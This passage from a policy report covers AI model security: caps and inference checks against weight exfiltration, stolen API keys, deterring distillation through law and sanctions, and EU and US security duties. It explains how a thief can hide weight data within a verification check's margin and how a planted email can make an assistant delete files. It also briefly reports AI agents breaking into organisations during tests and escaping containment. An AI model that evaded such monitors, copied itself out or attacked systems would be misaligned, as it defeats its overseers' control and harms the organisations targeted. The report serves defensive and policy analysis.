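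When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it expected its caps on outbound data to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft of model weights very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. Setting the caps had already helped in another way, by forcing staff to learn which data was leaving and why. A cap has to cover the whole data centre, because a thief who controls 10,000 servers could take a ten-thousandth of the weights from each.

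### Checking what the model sends

Even a strict cap has to let answers through, and a thief who controls a server can hide pieces of the weights in them by changing the model's words in ways a reader wouldn't notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check by a separate, trusted server. A model picks each token partly with random numbers generated from a starting value, called a seed. The trusted server runs the same model on the same request with the same seed, which should produce nearly the same tokens. Small differences between machines prevent an exact match, so the check has to allow some margin, and the thief can still hide a little data within it.

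In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that this margin was less than 0.5 percent of the information in the output. They calculated that stealing a terabyte through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. If the thief could compress the weights sixteenfold, the theft would take about 12 days, so the check works best together with a cap. The check also needs extra computing power. The paper gives its false-positive rate as below 1 percent in the summary and as 0.01 percent further on, which would make a large difference to the number of false alarms staff have to handle.

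*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves the statistics so that a developer can check for stolen weights after every response without the risk of a false alarm growing over time. Some slow attacks still went undetected for 250 responses. According to the paper, such checks could slow the theft of weights enough to matter but can't stop someone from smuggling out a small secret, such as a password.

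Anthropic, which employs one of Rinberg's co-authors, has built a prototype that checks whether the answers its customers receive come from the right weights. It has also begun signing the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which has so far revealed one rare, harmless fault.

### How thieves find and use API keys

An API key is only a few dozen characters long, so limits on outgoing data offer no protection. Many thieves can get keys without breaking in. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal, one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there. Software tested these credentials and sent the working ones to a chat group, sorted into more than 100 types. A second system collected access tokens for GitHub accounts. Most of this criminal's confirmed break-ins began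 with credentials from these two systems.

Other thieves get keys from badly maintained machines. *LLMjacking*, a 2024 report by the cloud security company Sysdig, describes attackers who exploited an old flaw in a web server, found the owner's cloud credentials and tried to use them to reach ten AI services. The malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 also collected keys from every machine it ran on.

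A company's AI API key can be stolen even if the company makes no mistake. In several of the ShinyHunters intrusions, the attackers got victims' keys from the victims' software vendors. They used one of these keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain that they broke into. Their requests appeared under an innocent customer's account, which makes it harder for a developer to tell who is behind an attack.

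Thieves also sell access to people who can't or won't buy it legally. Sysdig traced one user of stolen credentials to a Russian university, where a student was getting help with a chatbot project. Cloud companies had restricted services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. But about 95 percent of the prompts Sysdig examined were role-play, much of it sexual. Sysdig could read prompts only where the thieves had left logging on, so its sample probably overrepresents careless users. Stolen keys also supply some of the proxy services through which Chinese laboratories reach American models.

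### What a stolen key costs its owner

Sysdig, which sells protection against such thefts, estimated in May 2024 that a thief could use up more than 46,000 dollars' worth of Claude 2 in a day. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the figure to more than 100,000 dollars a day for the more expensive Claude 3 Opus. Both figures are estimates of what a thief could spend, though news reports often present them as what victims lose. MSSP Alert notes that the lower one is based on nobody discovering the attack.

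Sysdig (2024) also mentions one actual victim, who owed 30,000 dollars after three hours. That is 10,000 dollars an hour, a higher rate than either estimate, so the estimates aren't absurd. But someone who uses a key to plan break-ins, as in Anthropic's case, may need far fewer tokens than a reseller with hundreds of customers. The key's owner in that case may therefore have lost far less than the two million dollars that three weeks at 100,000 dollars a day would imply.

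Sysdig's evidence of growth is also weak. Sysdig reports a tenfold rise in requests in July 2024, but about 76,000 of the roughly 85,000 requests it recorded came in two bursts, one of which lasted three hours.

### Protecting keys

The freight company can limit its losses in several ways, each with a drawback:

- **Short-lived keys.** If a key expires after an hour, a thief would need about 500 of them to continue for three weeks. Short-lived keys don't help while the thief still controls the machine that receives new ones. The company's programmers must also automate the renewal, and the assistant stops working if it fails.
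- **Spending limits.** If the assistant normally uses 40 dollars a day, a limit of 200 turns a possible loss of thousands into one of 200. It also stops the assistant on an unusually busy day, when the clerks need it most.
- **Usage alerts.** A sudden burst of requests at three in the morning should wake somebody up. A thief who uses the key lightly during office hours may never trigger an alert, and a low threshold will produce many false ones.

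These controls help little if the thief can change them. Sysdig saw attackers use stolen cloud credentials to turn on models that the owner had never activated, so even a company that doesn't use AI can receive a large AI bill. Some attackers also turned off the recording of prompts and answers. A separate log still showed most calls to a model, but not the prompts. Companies should therefore not let the credentials their programs use every day change limits or logs.

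A quick response to a stolen key can end the theft. In April 2026, an outsider warned Anthropic about contractors at companies that label its training data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Because the contractors had not taken any weights, they could no longer use the models once they lost the key.

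### Stolen computing capacity

A thief can also steal computing power without a key. Suppose the freight company runs a free model on its own server to sort invoices. To let the Hamburg office use it, a programmer opens the server to the internet and forgets to require a password. Anyone who finds the address can now send it requests. Search engines like Shodan make such servers easy to find, and the attack sessions GreyNoise counted show that attackers are looking for them.

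The company may not see an extra bill, because it owns the machine. But its invoices take longer to sort, it pays for more electricity, and a stranger can use a model that no developer monitors. If the server software also has a flaw like the one in vLLM, the intruder may be able to take control of the machine and copy any private data or specially trained weights on it. The simple remedy is to keep the server on the company's internal network and require a login, with the minor inconvenience that the Hamburg staff then have to connect through that network.

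Stolen cloud credentials can do more damage, because the thief can rent new machines in the victim's name. Sysdig recorded an attack that started more than 500 machines in 20 seconds to mine cryptocurrency. No person could have reacted in time, so a limit has to be in place beforehand, such as a cloud provider's cap on how many machines each customer can start. A low cap would have kept most of those 500 machines from starting, but a research team that suddenly needs 200 machines for an experiment would have to wait for approval.

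## What can the law do to attackers?

The law can punish attackers who can be identified and are within a court's jurisdiction, such as dishonest employees and some resellers of stolen access. It has done little to the Chinese laboratories that American companies accuse of mass distillation. By early December 2026, the US government had threatened these laboratories with sanctions but had apparently imposed none for distillation.

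### When a penalty deters

Suppose an attacker gains G from an attack, would suffer a penalty F if punished, and puts the chance of punishment at p. The threat outweighs the gain if

p × F > G

The chance of punishment therefore has to exceed G ÷ F. The amounts below are invented, and prison is converted into money.

| Attacker and penalty | Gain | Penalty | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who takes secrets to a start-up: prison | $1 million | $5 million | 20% |
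| Foreign reseller of stolen keys: loss of a website | $200,000 | $20,000 | Over 100% |
| Laboratory that distils a rival's model: account bans | $50 million | $1 million | Over 100% |
| The same laboratory: loss of American chips | $50 million | $300 million | 17% |
| Intelligence service that steals weights: sanctions on a front company | $500 million | $5 million | Over 100% |

If the chance of punishment needed to deter an attacker is over 100 percent, the penalty is smaller than the gain, so even certain punishment would not deter them. Bans and seizures can still be worthwhile in such cases because they interrupt the attack and reduce the attacker's gain.

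F includes only the harm that the punishment adds to what the attacker already faces. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, over support for China's military. Threatening to list Zhipu again for distillation would add little to F.

### Contracts and account bans

A developer can ban an account on suspicion, without proving anything in court. Developers do this constantly, and it works against anyone with an account, but proxy networks replace the banned accounts.

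To win a suit for breach of contract, the developer must prove that the defendant accepted its terms, broke them and caused a loss. That is difficult if the account holder used a false name. A contract also binds only the parties to it, so a laboratory that buys transcripts from a data vendor may never have agreed to the developer's terms. Even if the developer wins, an American judgment is hard to collect from a company whose assets are all in China. Alibaba is more exposed because its shares trade in New York and it does business in the United States, as Uren reports Anthropic reminded lawmakers in its June letter.

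### Computer-misuse law

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read "exceeding authorised access" narrowly. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held that he had not broken this law, because he had not entered any part of the system that was closed to him.

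By that reasoning, a customer with a genuine account who trains a rival model on the answers has probably only broken a contract. Someone who uses the freight company's stolen API key has no authorisation and is much easier to prosecute. Lawyers could argue either way about whether someone who opened an account with forged documents is authorised.

The author of planted text never logs in, but the statute also punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. An email that makes the freight company's assistant delete a shared folder seems to fit, and the hidden instruction would be good evidence of intent. If the email instead makes the assistant send out invoices, a prosecutor would probably have to argue that the sender gained unauthorised access through the assistant.

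Victims can also sue under this statute, though they usually must have lost at least 5,000 dollars within a year. The victim in Sysdig's report who owed 30,000 dollars after three hours would easily qualify, but would have to find the thief before suing.

### Trade-secret law and the Ding case

American law protects a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. To prove theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took the secret without permission, for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. Economic espionage, a more serious crime, requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

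In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade secret theft. Ding had copied confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. While still at Google, he had dealings with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each espionage count and 10 years for each theft count.

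Ding was unusually easy to prosecute because Google could trace the uploads to one employee, and he lived in California, where the FBI could arrest him. Even so, his conviction came more than three years after the first uploads. The case may deter other employees, but it could not recover anything that had already reached China.

Distillation is a poor fit for trade-secret law. A developer sells its model's answers to the public, so it can hardly call them secret, and the law explicitly allows reverse engineering. The case is stronger for hidden reasoning traces, because the developer tries to conceal them and an attacker who uses fake accounts obtains them by misrepresentation, which the law counts as improper. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, recommends that Congress settle the matter by deeming such extraction to be connected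 with trade-secret theft. That would make it easier to use sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022.

### Microsoft's suit against resellers

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had stolen API keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service and sold other people access to the service, along with software to bypass its safeguards. Buyers used these to make harmful images.

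A company can file such a suit before it knows who the defendants are. The court let Microsoft seize a website the operation relied on, and Microsoft used the seizure to gather evidence. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

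In a civil suit, Microsoft only has to show that its account is more likely true than not, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. But it is unlikely to collect damages in Iran, so defendants there had less to fear than the one in Britain. A reseller who lost only a website can set up another, so the suit probably did more to disrupt this group than to deter others.

### Export controls, the Entity List and financial sanctions

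The US government can act against a foreign company without taking it to court. It can add the company to the Entity List, which makes it hard for the company to buy American chips, software and equipment. To do this, officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company acts against US national security or foreign policy. A committee of government departments can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

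This hurts the company less if it can get chips another way. IAPS cites reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington did not allow Nvidia to sell there. Other Chinese companies rent chips abroad. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) says the rule requires a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power through overseas data centres. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* says some operators that already provide such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

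The November rule covers companies headquartered in China whether or not they have used distillation, so it does not punish the practice, and a laboratory gains nothing under the rule by stopping. The rule may even make distillation more attractive, because answers from an American model can partly replace computing power. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers value distillation partly because one expensive query can be reused many times as training data.

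Financial sanctions go further than the Entity List. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block a company's property that is in the United States or held by Americans. Americans then cannot do business with the company, and those who wilfully do so risk up to 20 years in prison. Sanctions can seriously damage a company that needs dollars, American customers or American investors, but they have little effect on a small proxy service that takes payment through Chinese apps.

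### What Washington has done about distillation

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, signed a memorandum stating that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. According to the Just Security analysis *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum named no company (Defense One, 2026). The Next Web reported that it was a statement of policy and announced no sanctions. On 24 April, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

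The threats became more specific over the summer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when covert, large-scale distillation amounts to intellectual-property theft, according to The Straits Times. In September, US agencies publicly accused Chinese companies by name. But as of mid-October, the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

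On 23 November, Commerce did add the Singapore-based data-centre company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) links the additions to a scandal over restricted chips reaching China, so they are weak evidence of how Washington will treat distillation.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April. It would punish what it calls a model extraction attack, the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The attacker must also do at least one of the following:

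- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- break terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's output this way

Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of the queries, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic linked MiniMax to its campaign in this way. The bill also covers foreign companies that knowingly sell accounts to users in banned places, but exempts services that only disguise a user's location so that people can speak freely online.

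The third condition makes the definition very broad. A university group in Beijing that trained a small model on a few thousand lawfully purchased answers could count as an attacker, because the bill sets no minimum scale. In effect, the conduct the government may sanction would depend partly on each developer's terms of service. Officials could choose not to sanction such a group, but a minimum scale or a requirement of fraud would be a better safeguard.

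As introduced, the bill works in these steps:

1. Within 180 days, the government identifies the attackers and account suppliers.
2. It publishes the names of those who carried out or directed attacks in the past year.
3. Within 210 days, the Entity List committee votes on whether to list the companies responsible for attacks that took place after the first assessment, and their majority-owned affiliates.
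4. The president may block the property of any of the identified companies, but does not have to.

The compulsory vote would therefore not cover the 2026 campaigns. This gives laboratories a reason to stop before the assessment, but it also lets them keep what they have already copied without facing the vote. Commerce already has the power to list them, so the bill mainly adds deadlines and a public record.

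According to IAPS, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April and moved most of the State Department's duties under it to Commerce. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, including the cost of five full-time-equivalent employees. The office expected "very few additional people and entities" to face penalties for violating export or sanctions law. That forecast covers people who trade with a listed company and does not estimate how many laboratories the bill would deter.

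In June, Huizenga offered the U.S. House of Representatives text as an amendment to a larger bill. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include three other measures against China's AI industry in the defence bill. These restrict chip sales, track exported chips and limit sales of chip-making equipment. Eastland does not mention H.R. 8283. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the committee's unanimous vote suggests that the bill could survive the change.

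A milder proposal from October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open models depend on. The proposal includes no penalties, so it could only reduce what attackers gain.

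### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued a directive placing export controls on two AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that it would restore customers' access.

Uren thinks the controls would probably have stopped Chinese distillation of these models, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using them. An export control depends on knowing who receives something and where. That is manageable for a shipment of chips, but an account that appears to belong to a Japanese company may serve a laboratory in Hangzhou. A developer that can't tell legitimate customers from prohibited ones has to exclude some legitimate customers or risk breaking the rule.

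After the reversal, Uren predicted that the grey market would soon find a way to sell Fable to Chinese customers. But Anthropic says Fable's technical safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempt to distil it. The safeguards served part of the purpose of the export controls without closing the model to everyone else.

### Why punishment is difficult

**Attribution.** Officials have to trace an account in Singapore through a shared proxy network to a company in China. This is easier if developers pool what they know. According to Just Security, uncertainty about antitrust law has limited what developers share, because competitors who exchange information can be accused of collusion. In 2014, US antitrust agencies reassured companies that sharing information about cyber threats was generally lawful. The Just Security article calls for a similar statement on distillation, followed by legal protection.

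Most of the public evidence against the accused laboratories comes from companies that compete with them. H.R. 8283 would have the government make its own assessment, which could test the companies' claims and, as Just Security hopes, show how much each laboratory depends on distillation. But the companies would still supply many of the logs, and officials could not publish the companies' confidential information without permission. An accused laboratory might learn that the government had found it guilty but not why. In a criminal trial like Ding's, by contrast, the defendant can examine and challenge the evidence.

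A laboratory can act through a company abroad, but the bill covers affiliates in which a listed company owns at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. If a laboratory owns 30 percent of a Malaysian firm itself and another 25 percent through a wholly owned subsidiary, the firm counts because the total is 55 percent. A firm owned by a businessman who is friendly with the laboratory would not meet this test, though it could still qualify as an account supplier. Officials face the same problem with chips. The Business Times cites a report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia on Alibaba's behalf.

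China has promised countermeasures, and Washington has already held back once. Uren cites a Reuters report from mid-June that Commerce had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List. The administration dropped the plan to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records showing that the same department had approved 75,000 advanced chips for Alibaba by 11 May, though none had been shipped by then and Nvidia later stopped such shipments. An attacker who learns of either decision will lower their estimate of p.

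### Would it help to check customers' identities?

Identity checks could raise the chance of punishment by showing who is behind an account. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train powerful models. It had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later. The proposal concerned rented computing power, so imposing similar requirements on model APIs would need separate rules.

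The grey market already gets past such checks with forged documents or recruited stand-ins. If a stand-in opened the account, the developer has a real person's name, but that person has never heard of the laboratory. Investigators might trace the payments back to the supplier, but that takes far longer than opening another account.

Identity checks also raise attackers' costs. Suppose a convincing identity costs 50 dollars and lets a laboratory open one account. The 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter would then cost 1.25 million dollars, or about 4 cents for each of the 28.8 million exchanges. A laboratory that hopes to save tens of millions of dollars would pay that, but a reseller who offers students cheap access might not be able to. If fewer students bought access, laboratories would have fewer innocent customers to hide among.

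Identity checks would also burden honest customers, who would have to hand over documents that a thief could steal. Some people have no accepted documents. If a check wrongly rejected 1 percent of a million genuine applicants, it would turn away 10,000 people. Checking only customers who want very large volumes or especially capable models therefore makes more sense than checking everyone who opens an account. Laboratories would respond by splitting their traffic across smaller accounts, as Moonshot's relay did, but they would then need many more identities.

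### The case for and against sanctions

An article in Just Security argues that only government can make distillation not worth doing, because developers' defences leave the laboratories that do it with large benefits and few risks. It favours optional sanctions over automatic ones because the president can offer to withhold optional sanctions if a laboratory stops. But that discretion also gives a laboratory reason to expect the president to trade the sanctions away in a larger deal with China. The threat would be more credible if the government specified the punishable conduct, the required evidence and the penalty in advance.

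Uren doubts that the United States has enough leverage. He considers penalties for particular companies more promising than trying to break up the grey market, but expects the wider relationship with China to hinder them. Sanctions would also burden American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to listed laboratories, and companies that built products on free Chinese models might not know whether they could continue. Once a laboratory has published its weights, other developers can build on them, so penalties on named companies cannot easily stop abilities from spreading.

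So far, measures that make copying harder seem to have had more effect than threats of punishment. Reuters reported in The Business Times that Zhipu's next major model, GLM-5.5, has missed its planned November release, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. These accounts come from unnamed people, who may find it convenient to blame outside interference for a late product. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week and says it matches much larger ones.

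Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Lin, expects the safeguards to have an effect sooner than limits on computing power, because copied answers mostly help laboratories improve existing models between major releases. The limits should matter more for training new flagship models. Some analysts think Huawei's chips could fill part of the gap by 2027.

Sanctions are most likely to change the behaviour of a company like Alibaba, which has American investors and customers to lose, if officials can prove fraud and are willing to act. A small proxy operator has less to lose but depends on payment services and foreign phone numbers, which other governments could help to cut off. Neither approach would deter an intelligence service that wants a model's weights, because it values them far more than any company it might lose to sanctions.

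## What must developers do to defend their systems, and who checks?

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have a legal duty to secure them, and since August 2026 the European Commission can inspect these developers and fine them. By December it had sent questions but had not fined anyone. The American state laws mostly require large developers to publish a security policy and follow it. A company that only uses a model, like the freight company, has few duties under AI law and is liable for most leaks under older data-protection law.

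| Rule | Who must comply | Who checks | Highest fine | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Mostly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
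| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duty | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | National authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | Since September 2026 |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR), security duties | Anyone who handles personal data | Data-protection authorities | €10 million or 2% of turnover | Since May 2018 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, chiefly those with revenue above $500 million | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
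| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A state office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From January 2027 |

Under the EU rules, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million per violation in California.

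### The most capable models in the EU

Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, a provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

The Act doesn't define "adequate". Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories must choose a Security Goal, which names the kinds of attacker their defences should stop. The measures depend on that goal. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists measures such as preventing unauthorised network access and protecting unreleased weights. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*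 lists measures against insiders: background checks on people who could reach the weights, training in how to spot insider threats, isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out, and checks of training data for tampering.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model. The report must state the Security Goal, describe the defences in place and explain how they meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's report on securing weights. A signatory may replace a listed defence with another if it explains why the replacement works. The report must also include any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. For its most capable models, the signatory normally updates the report at least every six months.

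This gives inspectors something specific to check, but each provider sets its own goal. A provider that planned only for ordinary criminals could meet its goal and still have its weights stolen by a foreign intelligence service. The AI Office can challenge the goal, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* also shows that the security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for weight theft, since a thief could download a better model for free. But it covers more models each time somebody publishes the weights of a stronger one, and the servers that run an exempt model may still hold customers' confidential conversations.

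### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, and that the AI Office prefers to begin with informal technical discussions.

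Two disclosures in July pushed it towards formal action. OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic said Claude had attacked three organisations, also during tests. Although nobody outside the companies had attacked these models, weak containment and monitoring made the break-ins possible, and the AI Act's security duties overlap with both safeguards.

In late August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission used some requests to ask how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, whether outsiders test the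 models, and how providers monitor them after release. Other requests concerned copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the companies that received the security questions. The requests are binding, and a provider that ignores one or gives misleading answers can be fined for that alone.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon that both had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, even when they have a duty to report.

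The two companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't cover what happened. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether it does. Some legal experts think the Act applies only to models on the market, and these were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. No court has ruled on this yet. If one sided with the companies, developers would have weaker legal reasons to contain a model in the months before release, when it may have the fewest safeguards.

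In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson said that the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine models itself and depend less on what companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups object to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. The groups want officials who can verify evaluation results and the computing power a developer uses.

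### High-risk systems

Article 15 applies to AI systems in sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants or running critical infrastructure. It comes closest to listing the attacks in the public taxonomies. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the official text, which requires resilience against outsiders who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must be able to prevent, detect and respond to:

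- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model

Prompt injection is not on the list, but it would probably still count, because a planted instruction is an outsider's attempt to change what the system does. It is less clear how much resilience the Article requires. The defences only have to suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", and no known defence stops every injection. A regulator could accept a 2 percent attack success rate for a system that sorts applications and reject the same rate for one that controls a water supply.

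In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55, and want technical standards to connect the legal terms with research on machine learning. There is some time to write these standards, because the EU has postponed the duties for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Nobody has therefore enforced Article 15 yet.

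### Software that attackers are already exploiting

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The same first two deadlines apply to a severe security incident, but the final report is due a month after the notification. Manufacturers must also tell affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

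Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* describes a severe incident in which an attacker compromises the channel a manufacturer uses to release security updates. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 is very similar. If the company behind LiteLLM counts as a manufacturer selling in the EU, it had one day to warn the authorities. In March, PyPI removed the malware within three hours, so a warning after 24 hours would have come too late to stop the downloads. But it could still have reached companies that had not yet cancelled their stolen credentials.

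The duty leaves out a good deal:

- **Flaws that nobody has exploited.** When researchers find a flaw first, as they did with EchoLeak, the manufacturer doesn't have to report it under this rule.
- **Some hosted services.** Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) explains that software which runs remotely, and which users only access, is not necessarily a covered product. An AI agent on its vendor's servers may therefore fall outside, while the same agent installed on a customer's computer falls inside.
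- **Open-source stewards, for now.** These are organisations that support free software without selling it. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) says they come under the obligation in December 2027.

National authorities enforce the reporting duty, but most of the Act, apparently including its article on fines, doesn't apply until December 2027. Manufacturers submit reports through a web form run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The form doesn't yet accept voluntary reports of near misses, which could warn other companies before an attack succeeds.

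### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to follow its own framework, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and it may black out details that would help an attacker.

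Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. But under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), stolen weights count as such an incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. This clause would not require a developer to report that a spy had copied a leading model if nobody was hurt. California's whistleblower rules use a slightly wider definition, which includes property damage but not a fall in the developer's share value. Signatories of the EU's Code, by contrast, agree to report serious breaches, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

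*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that a national law should let agencies set security standards and hold companies to them. ARI prefers the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections and barred the release of models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign that December is closer to California's SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's usual 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

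The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so no regulator can fine a company for breaking it. A company that advertised its compliance but ignored the accord might still face a claim for deceiving its customers.

### Technical standards

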